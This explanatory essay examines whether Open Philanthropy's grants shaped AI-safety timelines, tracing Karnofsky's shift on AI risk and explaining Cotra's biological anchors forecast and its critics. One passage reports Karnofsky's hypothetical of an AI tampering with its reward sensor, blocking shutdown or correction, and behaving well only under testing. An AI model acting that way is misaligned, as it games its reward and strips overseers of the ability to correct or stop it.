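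Yudkowsky also suspected that outside forecasters had told the funder what it wanted to hear. He claimed that a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, had given AI a 1 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter looked up what was probably the same forecast and found that it implied at least 5 per cent. But superforecasters consistently expected slower progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did, whereas forecasters who wanted to please the funder would have predicted faster progress. In 2022 they predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025.

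Yudkowsky replied that the forecasters might have sensed that the funder secretly wanted disagreement, in the direction of longer timelines and lower risk, and pointed to the winners of the funder's contest for essays challenging its views. The commenter he was arguing with answered that one could just as easily tell the opposite story, in which the funder wants extreme forecasts so that its own look moderate. If a theory of financial pressure predicts both agreement and disagreement with the funder, neither can be used to test it. Yudkowsky partly conceded, accepting that he should move somewhat towards the view that the forecasters had made an honest mistake.

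### Bad news and silence

Grantees can also mislead a funder by leaving things out. Rowe argues that they have strong incentives to play down failures, especially when one funder dominates, because everyone in an organisation could lose their job after a single bad conversation with Open Philanthropy. They also don't report on each other, for fear of seeming uncooperative or looking as if they want a rival's money. Rowe's worst example is pervasive sexual harassment by certain individuals, which Rowe understands was widely known among staff at many animal welfare organisations for several years before major funders heard of it. Eleanor McAree, who manages a portfolio of animal welfare grants, commented that a grantee had admitted the previous week that a programme was not working out, and that she found the admission refreshing because it was so rare.

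People who keep something that serious from a funder could also keep quiet about their doubts over a forecast. However, Rowe guesses that the problem is worse in animal welfare and global health than among groups working on catastrophic risks, whose staff seem more comfortable saying something that hurts their own project if it is more honest. Anyone who cites the essay as evidence about AI safety should cite this guess too.

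People can keep quiet about their views for reasons other than money. One person who replied to Yudkowsky remembered a private talk that about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI gave in 2018. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that talking openly would convince others that AI was important to get into, without convincing them that it was dangerous. If that account is right, public statements at the time made the funder's circle look more relaxed about timing than it was. Someone who later compared the public and private views could easily blame the grants for the gap.

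### Power or respect

Two of Rowe's cases are about beliefs. Leaders at two organisations separately told Rowe something like "I don't think I fully grasp this argument", then said they had moved heavily towards it because a funder held it and seemed to have thought about it a lot. Both decisions had large consequences. Neither leader mentioned a grant, and by their own account they trusted the funder's judgment.

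Ozzie Gooen, commenting under Rowe's essay, thought that a lot of this came from Open Philanthropy being powerful more than from its being respected. An organisation that relies on one funder has good reason to do what that funder likes, even when it disagrees. A commenter called Jason accepted this for actions but said that beliefs were another matter. If an organisation does something mainly because the funder is powerful, it should at least be honest with itself about the reason. That is hard, because working every day on something you think unimportant is unpleasant, and the easiest relief is to decide that it is important after all. (Psychologists call this reducing cognitive dissonance.)

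Gooen broadly agreed. He thought power and incentives often come first and an organisation's ideas then adjust to be convenient, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. He added that this was true of everyone's beliefs, and that the ones Open Philanthropy likes may have replaced others that suited a different donor. Daniela Yamamoto, who had spent nearly a decade in fundraising, thought that when a few funders supply 30 to 50 per cent of an organisation's revenue, their opinions are almost bound to shape its strategy. She added that many organisations also trust these opinions because funders see more of the field.

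The former Berkeley researcher guessed that the deference in AI safety had more to do with the funder's reputation for good thinking than with its grants. The researcher compared it to the way many people on LessWrong defer to Yudkowsky, and thought that both camps underestimated how much they deferred. Yudkowsky has no comparable budget, so a community can form around someone's views on AI without large grants, though grants may still add to the effect. Rowe pointed out that reputation and money are hard to separate once funders give keynote speeches at a movement's conferences, since the money then brings social standing as well.

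Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had been in these discussions at Oxford, granted that it was somewhat "confounding" that the reports' writers worked at a big funder, but he thought this mattered much less than having anyone push the conversation forward in such detail. Yudkowsky replied that the funder's staff were "very earnest people" who had failed to keep what pleased their own funders and friends from influencing their beliefs. He was similarly vague when asked how funding could spoil the work of sincere grantees. He expected a mixture of selection and people knowing implicitly where their money came from, and had no estimate of the share of each. So even the best-known advocate of the financial explanation does not claim that pressure was the main cause.

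### Counting one opinion twice

Jason's comment under Rowe's essay makes a second point, which holds even if every grantee is honest. A funder's opinion already has a large effect through the work it pays for. Suppose Open Philanthropy decides that a line of research is important and funds eight groups to do it. They publish papers, hire graduates and fill a conference programme. A newcomer sees eight groups at work and reasonably concludes that the research matters, then becomes more confident on learning that Open Philanthropy agrees. But Open Philanthropy funded the groups because it already held that opinion, so the newcomer has counted its judgment twice.

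Jason suggested that people might give the funder's opinions roughly no weight when forming their own, even if they have to act on those opinions. This seems too strong. Rowe, who thinks deference has gone much too far, still sees good reasons to listen to grantmakers, because they compare many projects, look further ahead, and have no stake in believing that a particular team will succeed. And an argument in Cotra's report would be just as good or bad if a university had published it. A better rule is to count the funder's judgment once and then ask what each group has added to it. A group adds something if it tested the argument and reported what it found. A group that was already doing the research when the funder found it has also made its own judgment, though from the outside it may look exactly like one that the grant created.

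## The view that the agreement came before the grants

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom were writing about the dangers of advanced AI years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in 2015, so neither the funder's reports nor its money can explain what they believed then. The funder may have taken its opinions from people it later paid, then chosen grantees who already held them. Readers can check much of this against dates, because Holden Karnofsky published his views on AI risk both before and after he changed his mind.

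### Karnofsky's early doubts

Karnofsky gave his fullest account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, the long version of a blog post of 6 September 2016, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He first heard the case for AI risk in 2007. People who later joined the effective altruism community, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, told him about Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. They also pointed him to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, an essay of about five pages that concludes that a utilitarian should above all try to reduce existential risk.

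Very powerful AI seemed possible to him in principle, and he saw no particular reason to assume that its aims would match human values. In a June blog post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote of "enormous risks and upsides associated with artificial intelligence" and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate. Five years before the funder's first AI grant, then, he accepted part of what the field now agrees on, and he had learned it from people in and around the institute.

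The lack of expert support made Karnofsky hesitant. If the arguments were good, he reasoned, some qualified people would have endorsed them, so experts probably had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. He also doubted that anyone could do useful work so early. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, then a supporter of the institute, suggested research on "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from what its makers expected. Karnofsky replied that some of the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

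He set out his objections at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012. As he understood it, the institute thought someone might build an AI vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. The AI would try to maximise some measure of success (a "utility function"), and nobody could stop it. Since human values are a tiny subset of the possible goals, the AI would essentially wipe out humanity unless its makers took great care to give it a "Friendly" goal. The institute therefore wanted to work out a theory of Friendliness first.

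Karnofsky replied that the theory would not be safe to use. He put the chance of a catastrophic result above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because its makers would be relying on a complex theory they had never tested. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" would work out the best action and then carry it out. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that advanced AI could too.

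His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to an AI that beat people at everything. More gradual progress might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

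In his post, Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the institute. He said those who cared about existential risk could set their money aside for other organisations, and he called the cause itself fairly promising. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either right or had no clear published answer. The post became the most upvoted article LessWrong had ever had, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page.

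### Why he changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. He learned that most of their colleagues had no interest in the institute's questions or feared looking unserious if they discussed them. He did not find the strong counterarguments he had expected them to have.

The biggest change came with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. When Karnofsky skimmed it before publication, its message seemed very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won praise from public figures, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with people's was a problem. Critics of the book did not use Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that the distinction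 explained their lack of interest. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist.

Technical developments also mattered. He had guessed that people would be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions, and that agents would be no easier to build than tools. Recent progress in deep learning, which trains large networks on data, and in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, made him think both guesses could well be wrong.

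By his own account, the reaction to a familiar argument moved him more than any new argument did. That was reasonable, since he had rejected the argument partly because of how experts had seemed to react to it. But experts having no ready objection to an argument is much weaker evidence for it than experts checking it and accepting it. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the issue than Bostrom or some of MIRI's staff. There is little doubt that he was the one being influenced up to 2015, because he had argued against the institute in public when he could have kept quiet, and then came to agree with much of what it had been saying.

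### The advisers behind the first forecast

The funder's first public timeline appeared in 2015 in GiveWell's overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which called it plausible that people would build systems able to do many or all cognitive tasks "some time this century". By May 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support a figure of at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent.

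He considered surveys of AI researchers first. The most useful, he thought, was a 2014 survey co-written by Bostrom, in which the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do most human professions would exist by 2024. But he thought the respondents had answered without much thought, and he gave much more weight to long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He thought all three were at the cutting edge of AI research, but warned that they were fairly junior and not representative of the field.

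The advisers and three other early-career researchers were listing "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI could not yet reproduce. Karnofsky was not sure that the list was especially long, or that anything on it would require decades of trial and error. Further work on deep learning might solve many of the problems. Combining the researchers' estimates gave at least a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. Karnofsky wrote that he could have reached a much lower figure if they had given different odds.

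He did not expect the essay to convince outsiders. He said readers would have to become experts or build similar relationships with technical advisers to reach the same view of the open problems. So the forecast that justified giving AI such a high priority in 2016 depended partly on trust in a few friends, and readers could not check that part. The 2020 report at least let them see the assumptions and change them.

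Amodei soon joined OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, whose blog posts Karnofsky had recommended in 2016 as one approach to making AI safe. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that both men were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano was thus advising the funder in the years before Cotra's forecast came out. Even in 2025, a forum user guessing the funder's old odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad used Christiano's published estimate of 8 per cent.

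This is the clearest case of the funder taking advice from people whose employer it later paid. The advice came first, so the 2017 grant did not buy it. But researchers can gain from telling a wealthy friend that their field is about to change the world, even if they believe it. Money could therefore have influenced the advice before there was any grant, and nothing Karnofsky published rules that out.

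### What the funder changed

Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, also from 2016, kept the central concern of MIRI's position but changed much of the rest.

| Question | The institute's view, as Karnofsky summarised it in 2012 | Karnofsky's view in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of AI matters? | An AI far more intelligent than people in every relevant way | Any AI with an effect comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution |
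| When might it arrive? | Possibly in 20 to 100 years | At least a 10% chance within 20 years, but quite possibly more than 100 years away |
| What happens by default? | It essentially wipes out humanity | Mostly good results, with some risk of global catastrophe |
| What should people do now? | Develop a theory of Friendliness | Fund technical research, policy analysis and training, with help from mainstream AI researchers |

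Karnofsky kept the concern that an AI might pursue the goal its makers had written down instead of the one they had in mind. His example was a system trained to maximise a reward signal. If capable enough, it could learn to alter the sensor that measures its reward so that it always reports the maximum, and then prevent anyone from shutting it down or changing it back. It might pass every test and do this only once it was in real-world use. This is close to what the institute had feared, but Karnofsky now described it in terms of machine learning systems that companies were already building.

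He was less pessimistic than the institute, which considered disaster nearly certain. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident did "not have a high overall likelihood", partly because he expected people to take precautions. He still thought it likely enough to matter a great deal, and said he could change his mind significantly within a year or two. He also rejected the argument, which some of the institute's supporters had made to him, that donors should support AI safety even if it had only an infinitesimal chance of working. The institute's leading figures rejected that argument too.

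The funder gave more attention to what governments, companies and other powerful groups might do with AI. Karnofsky worried about authoritarians and terrorists using it, and wanted policy institutions to plan for such cases. Daniel Dewey, who worked on the funder's AI grants, began his 2017 talk *Potential risks from advanced AI* with these "strategic risks" because he thought the effective altruism community had paid them less attention. Karnofsky also dropped his earlier objection that current research would be useless by the time powerful AI arrived. He now thought powerful AI might arrive sooner, and he had heard of technical problems that seemed worth working on even if it didn't.

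These changes make it possible to tell some later influences apart. A grantee who worried in 2008 about an AI pursuing the wrong goal probably got the idea from Yudkowsky, Bostrom or someone close to them. Someone who uses the phrase "transformative AI" is using the funder's term, even if they learned it from somebody else. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain is much more pessimistic than anything Karnofsky wrote in 2016.

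### The 2017 forecasts at Oxford

The private forecasts that Toby Ord collected at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute help test whether its staff shared the funder's timeline. The eight participants were well-known staff members, including Ord but not Bostrom. Their median years for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a middle value of 2034.

Open Philanthropy's public position at the time was that transformative AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. The typical Oxford participant gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2034. The estimates are compatible because Karnofsky had given only a minimum, but nobody could have copied a median of 2034 from it. Six of the eight medians are also earlier than the 2050 median that Cotra later published. Some of the difference may come from the definitions, because Ord asked about AGI and Cotra forecast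 transformative AI, which need not match people at every task.

The funder does not seem to have copied Oxford either. If it had, Cotra's 2020 report would probably have given an earlier date. Another participant in the discussion where Ord posted the results remembered that several people close to the funder had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017, and that the funder's circle generally expected powerful AI sooner than the date in the report.

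The exercise cannot show what the institute's staff thought before they had any of the funder's money. Ord gave only the year of the exercise. The first grant, in 2016, was to help the institute hire a biosecurity researcher. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $1,995,425 in general support. A much larger award for work on AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy followed in July 2018. Open Philanthropy later updated the amount of that award several times, and lists it as $12,250,810 among its grants to the institute. Most, but not all, of the money therefore came after the exercise.

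The eight forecasts were not independent. Five of the medians fall between 2032 and 2035, a narrow range for such an uncertain question. The participants worked in the same place. The commenter who remembered timelines of 10 to 20 years also recalled that a couple of leading safety researchers had begun arguing for five. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had also frightened people. Drawing the curves separately stopped the participants from copying each other on the day, but they had probably been discussing the question for months.

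### How selection creates agreement

Selection can strongly affect how many grantees agree with a funder. Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants and 20 of them think AI could cause a catastrophe. If the funder supports 15 of those 20 and one of the other 80, about 94 per cent of its grantees share its concern, compared with 20 per cent of applicants. The percentage would be the same whether the 15 were right or wrong.

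Karnofsky openly favoured a version of this in the long 2016 document, where he wrote that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is give open-ended support to people and communities that "deeply share the philanthropist's values and goals for the world". He thought effective altruism was the most likely place to find them, and the funder had begun making grants to help that community grow. People could share those values and still disagree about when AI would arrive. But concern about AI was by then common in the community, so a funder that chose people from it for their values would also get many who worried about AI.

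Selection also affected who worked for the funder. Nick Beckstead, who led the grants to the effective altruism community, had come from the Future of Humanity Institute. Dewey had worked there and at the Future of Life Institute, and had been a research associate at MIRI. Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI when Karnofsky criticised it, later led the funder's grantmaking on AI governance. When they assessed an application from one of those organisations, they already knew the arguments and had probably accepted many of them before joining the funder.

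Agreement with MIRI does not fully explain the grants, though. In 2017, when OpenAI got $30 million and university groups almost $10 million, MIRI got $3.75 million. Dewey was reluctant to give it more, partly because its research had won little support among AI researchers. If the funder had wanted people who shared the original worry in its strongest form, MIRI would have been the obvious choice. The funder seems to have preferred people who took the risk seriously and could also work with the mainstream of the field. That preference would favour moderate risk estimates, which is close to Yudkowsky's later complaint.

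In 2016 Karnofsky worried about an "echo chamber" in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his views. To get other opinions, the funder asked to talk to 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had 25 of these conversations. It found fewer strong sceptics than it expected, and most of those with an opinion seemed broadly supportive. But few of them had spent much time on the question, and a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the search may have missed the people who disagreed most.

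### People who came later

The funder didn't influence agreement that existed before the grants, but that agreement can still have a single source. MIRI, the Oxford institute and Karnofsky's advisers belonged to overlapping circles and had read many of the same things. If Bostrom persuaded both Karnofsky and a researcher in 2014, their later agreement partly reflects how persuasive Bostrom was, even if no money ever passed between the two.

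This account best fits the founders and early staff of the older organisations. It explains much less about people who entered the field after 2020. A student who first came across AI risk in 2021 may have read Karnofsky's series or a summary of Cotra's report before anything by Yudkowsky. The student may already have worried about humanity's future, and a training programme may have chosen them for that reason. But they cannot have arrived with a median estimate of 2050 for transformative AI if they first saw that estimate in the funder's report.

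Oxford is an example of how this could happen. The 2018 award helped pay for an education and training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, and the funder lists two grants for the institute's research scholars, worth about $4.7 million together. So the new scholars who discussed drafts of Karnofsky's series in 2021 were reading arguments by the head of an organisation that helped pay for their programme. Some had probably worried about AI before they arrived. Their agreement with the series could have come from that worry, the drafts, trust in Karnofsky or the grant, and we cannot tell which from the fact that Bostrom wrote first.

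## The biological anchors forecast: how it works and how it was used

The 2050 median comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*. She worked on it at Open Philanthropy from about May 2019 to July 2020, and posted a draft on the forum LessWrong that September. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), she asked readers not to share its main charts on social media, because the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view and might contain errors. In an interview for an AI safety podcast the following year, she told Daniel Filan that she had been too sick of the project to finish it. Some people she respected had also worried that a slicker version would catch on in the technology industry and encourage investment in more powerful AI.

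Open Philanthropy was already making grants on the assumption that transformative AI had a substantial chance, in the tens of per cent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years, and it wanted to know whether there was a convincing case for this. Cotra told Filan that a good case would justify spending more on AI and help persuade the people the funder wanted to bring on board. If she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, she thought the funder would have moved towards slower work, such as programmes for high school students. So she knew which answer would support the existing grants, but she laid out her calculation openly enough for readers to see the many places where she had to use her own judgment.

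### From a brain to a training run

Cotra estimates the year when somebody could first afford to train a single AI model that would be transformative if widely copied. She accepts that a collection of specialised systems might get there sooner, but she focuses on a single model because she could estimate how much computation its training would take. She measures this in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

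She starts with the human brain because it proves that general intelligence is possible. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. It has roughly 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons), each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as one or a few operations. Sceptics suspect that a lot more computation goes on inside the neurons, but there are about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much as a synapse to dominate the total. Carlsmith's range still runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

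An AI model might need more computation than a brain, because engineers tend to do worse than evolution: eyes are sharper and smaller than cameras and take fewer resources to make, and solar panels are more efficient than leaves but take far more resources to produce. It might also need less, because a transformative model wouldn't need every human ability. Cotra also compared existing AI systems with animals whose brains do about as much computation, and thought it reasonable to call AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, about as sophisticated as a bee. Reviewing the report in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander admitted he had no idea what this meant. Cotra's best guess was that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per second.

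Training takes far more computation than running the finished model, because developers have to run it on an enormous number of examples. Cotra's model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3 had about 2 × 10^11. Judging by how much data existing language models needed as they grew, she estimated that a model this large would need about 10^13 examples. The cost is then

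training compute = (FLOP per second) × (number of examples) × (seconds per example).

If H is the number of seconds per example, this comes to 10^16 × 10^13 × H, or 10^29 × H. Cotra used ranges instead of single values, and her result centres on about 10^30 × H.

H is the "horizon", the time a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model guesses the next word and gets feedback at once. A program learning StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost. In evolution, the feedback takes an animal's lifetime, because it depends only on whether the animal reproduced. H can be small if AI can learn to run a research project by practising short tasks, but it could be months or years if AI has to finish whole projects before it learns anything.

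Nobody had studied this directly. Cotra expected horizons to grow, since they had already grown from seven seconds for programs that played Atari games in 2015 to between five and ten minutes for programs that played harder games in 2020. She considered short horizons of up to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), medium ones of up to a million seconds (12 days) and long ones of up to a billion seconds (32 years). The midpoint of the medium range on a logarithmic scale is about nine hours. With that horizon, training takes about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or 300 billion times as much as GPT-3.

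### The other anchors and their weights

Cotra added three estimates that don't scale up today's neural networks in this way. One is based on the computation a human brain does while it matures. At 10^15 FLOP per second for about 30 years, that is about 10^24 operations, only ten times as many as it took to train GPT-3. If AI could learn as efficiently as a child, somebody might have built transformative AI almost by accident. Cotra raised this estimate to 10^28 to allow for human engineering being worse than nature's. She still gave it little weight, because AI systems had always needed much more practice than people to learn the same task.

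At the other extreme, developers might have to repeat the whole evolutionary search that produced the brain. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with perhaps 10^20 alive at any moment. Cotra treats them all as nematode worms, reasoning that other animals hardly affect the total, and assumes each worm uses 10^5 FLOP per second. Multiplying these numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

The genome anchor lies between these extremes. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains, rather than through all possible brains. Cotra therefore imagines a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. This model needs far fewer examples, but each takes a long time, because nobody can judge a genome until the brain it builds has had time to act.

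| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP, median) | Weight | Better algorithms halve this every | Most they can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
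| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

Each anchor has its own wide range, and together they span about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra called the choice of weights "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise" and said it drew almost all the criticism she received. When she weighted every anchor equally as a check, the median hardly changed, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years changed a lot. That is awkward because the funder cared most about the early years, while Cotra was most confident about the median.

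She also reduced the odds of the cheapest possibilities because she thought that if a transformative model cost only $1 million to train, somebody would almost certainly have trained one already. This discount shrinks as the cost rises and disappears at about $30 billion. People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that she was ruling out their view in advance, and she more or less agreed. The low probability for the next few years is partly an assumption of the model, so it isn't independent evidence against very short timelines.

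### What somebody could afford

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion, many times the world's annual economic output. The forecast depends on how fast that cost falls and how much somebody will pay.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She guessed that hardware would improve about a million-fold over the next 80 years, after a trillion-fold gain in the previous 75.

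Her main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could aim directly at the image test, while nobody yet had a transformative model to improve. She warned that she had done very little research on this part, and later measurements showed that her rate was much too slow. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" for the limits on how much computation better algorithms could save.

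The most expensive training runs of 2020 probably cost a few million dollars. Cotra expected the cost of the largest run to reach about $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. She used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as a guide, which suggest that a government might spend about 0.75 per cent of GDP on such a project for about four years. Some critics found her ceiling absurdly high, and others thought it far less than transformative AI would be worth.

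For each year, Cotra estimated how much computation the biggest spender could buy. She compared this with her spread of estimates for the amount needed, which she expected to fall as algorithms improve. The share of that spread the spender could afford is the probability that it could buy enough by then. She put this probability at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

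This is the probability that somebody could afford the computation, which isn't quite the same as the probability of transformative AI. Cotra thought the model was probably too optimistic about the next few years, because developers might have the computers but lack the data, or regulators might stop them. She thought it was probably too pessimistic about the longer term, because over many decades somebody would probably find a cheaper way to build transformative AI. She judged that these errors roughly cancelled out around the median, which she rounded to 2050. She thought a reasonable person could put the median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

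In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that she had put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at roughly 15 per cent. The spreadsheet she had open while talking to Filan gave about 20 per cent. Both estimates support Karnofsky's 2016 claim that the probability was at least 10 per cent, which she had set out to check.

### A simplified version

Someone with a calculator can get most of the way to Cotra's date. Suppose transformative AI needs 10^34 FLOP, close to the estimate for a medium horizon. GPT-3 used 10^23 in 2020, which leaves a gap of 11 orders of magnitude. What has to close the gap is "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The logarithm of 3.6 to base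 ten is 0.556, so each year closes 0.556 of an order of magnitude, and

11 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 20 years.

That would put transformative AI in about 2040, more than ten years before the date in the full model.

One reason for the difference is that growth in the full model varies over time. It is very fast until 2025, while spending catches up. After that, spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, computation per dollar by 1.32 and algorithmic efficiency (for a medium horizon) by 1.41, for combined growth of about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.4 years instead of 1.8, and growth slows further as spending, hardware and algorithms approach their limits.

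The other reason is that Cotra isn't sure 10^34 is enough. She puts a quarter of her weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which need thousands or millions of times more compute, and another tenth on none of the anchors being enough. Those cases add little to the total before the middle of the century. The total therefore reaches 50 per cent only when there is enough compute for about three quarters of the remaining 65 per cent, including many cases where a medium-horizon model needs a lot of compute.

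### One model, several dates

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a visual guide to the report in 2022. Its author believed that the report had probably had a major influence on the views of many AI safety researchers, and had heard of people using the results in AI governance. But at over 200 pages, few had read it all. (The guide swaps the weights for short and long horizons, so even careful readers could slip.)

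Karnofsky found the biological anchors forecast the most informative forecast of transformative AI. In late 2021 he called it the biggest influence on his timelines that didn't depend on trusting somebody. This was a change from 2016, when he had relied largely on his technical advisers' odds. He still had to trust Cotra's judgment on the weights, however. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who summarised the report soon after it came out, put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and adopted the result, slightly modified, as his timeline.

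In his 2022 review, Alexander gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and none to long horizons, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of Cotra's, and assumed slower economic growth, slower price falls and faster improvement in algorithms. Some of these changes push the date in opposite directions, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He was uneasy that such rough estimates kept coming out near 2050, where other forecasters also put the date. The median on the prediction site Metaculus was also 2052, though the forecasters there could have read Cotra first.

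Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and became known for the scenario *AI 2027*, called Cotra's report the best work on the subject but got a very different answer. He changed each parameter in her spreadsheet to the value he thought right, and remembers getting a median of about 2030.

His 2021 post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* reduces the disagreement to one question: how likely is it that developers could build transformative AI with only the ideas of 2020 but a trillion times more computation (12 orders of magnitude, or "OOMs")? Cotra's weights imply a probability of roughly one half. Someone who thinks the probability is much higher should have a much earlier median date, even if they accept all her assumptions about prices and spending.

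In a later debate with Cotra, Kokotajlo said he centred his estimate of the training compute a few orders of magnitude below hers. He was less enthusiastic about the comparison with the brain than Cotra was, and less than he had once been. He also doubted that horizons mattered so much, because he expected that a lot of training on short tasks and a little on long ones would work after a few years of tinkering.

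A critic later told Kokotajlo that if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, he must have started with an intuition and then looked for parameters to match. Kokotajlo didn't think so. He remembered that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions and said he was happy to use a model for "articulating and refining" his own.

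This is some of the best evidence that the funder's research persuaded people. Kokotajlo accepted the framework, could say which assumptions he rejected and why, and reached a date 20 years from the funder's. Someone trying to please the funder, or just trusting it, would have had little reason to do that. But he was recalling this years later, and one forecaster's experience can't show how most grantees used the report.

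People who share a model can also share its errors, even if they disagree about its answer. If they change the weights on the anchors but keep the same rate of algorithmic progress, an error in that rate will push all their forecasts in the same direction. An outsider who sees medians from 2030 to 2065 might mistake them for independent estimates, when they partly rest on the same assumptions.

The funder's own reviewers also questioned the forecast's structure. David Roodman's April 2020 review mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, which announced in 2022 that the review was public. Cotra gives weight to several rival ways of estimating the same thing, including some she finds implausible. This avoids relying on a single guess, but makes the median depend on how much weight the less plausible guesses get.

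### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with a series of forecasters, ending with a character called OpenPhil. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain does 10^13 operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

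Yudkowsky thinks Moravec's method was flawed, not just his choice of biological number. In his view, the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the prediction. He compares Moravec's reasoning to concluding that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because the brain runs on 20 watts. That is obviously silly because brains and chips use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, he argues, but the comparison seems more reasonable because people know less about how.

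He thinks Cotra's wide ranges don't help, because averaging several irrelevant numbers produces another irrelevant number. He suspects they make things worse, since readers will probably give more authority to a long, serious report full of alternative calculations. He also points to "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always predict strong AI in 30 years, which matches Cotra's median.

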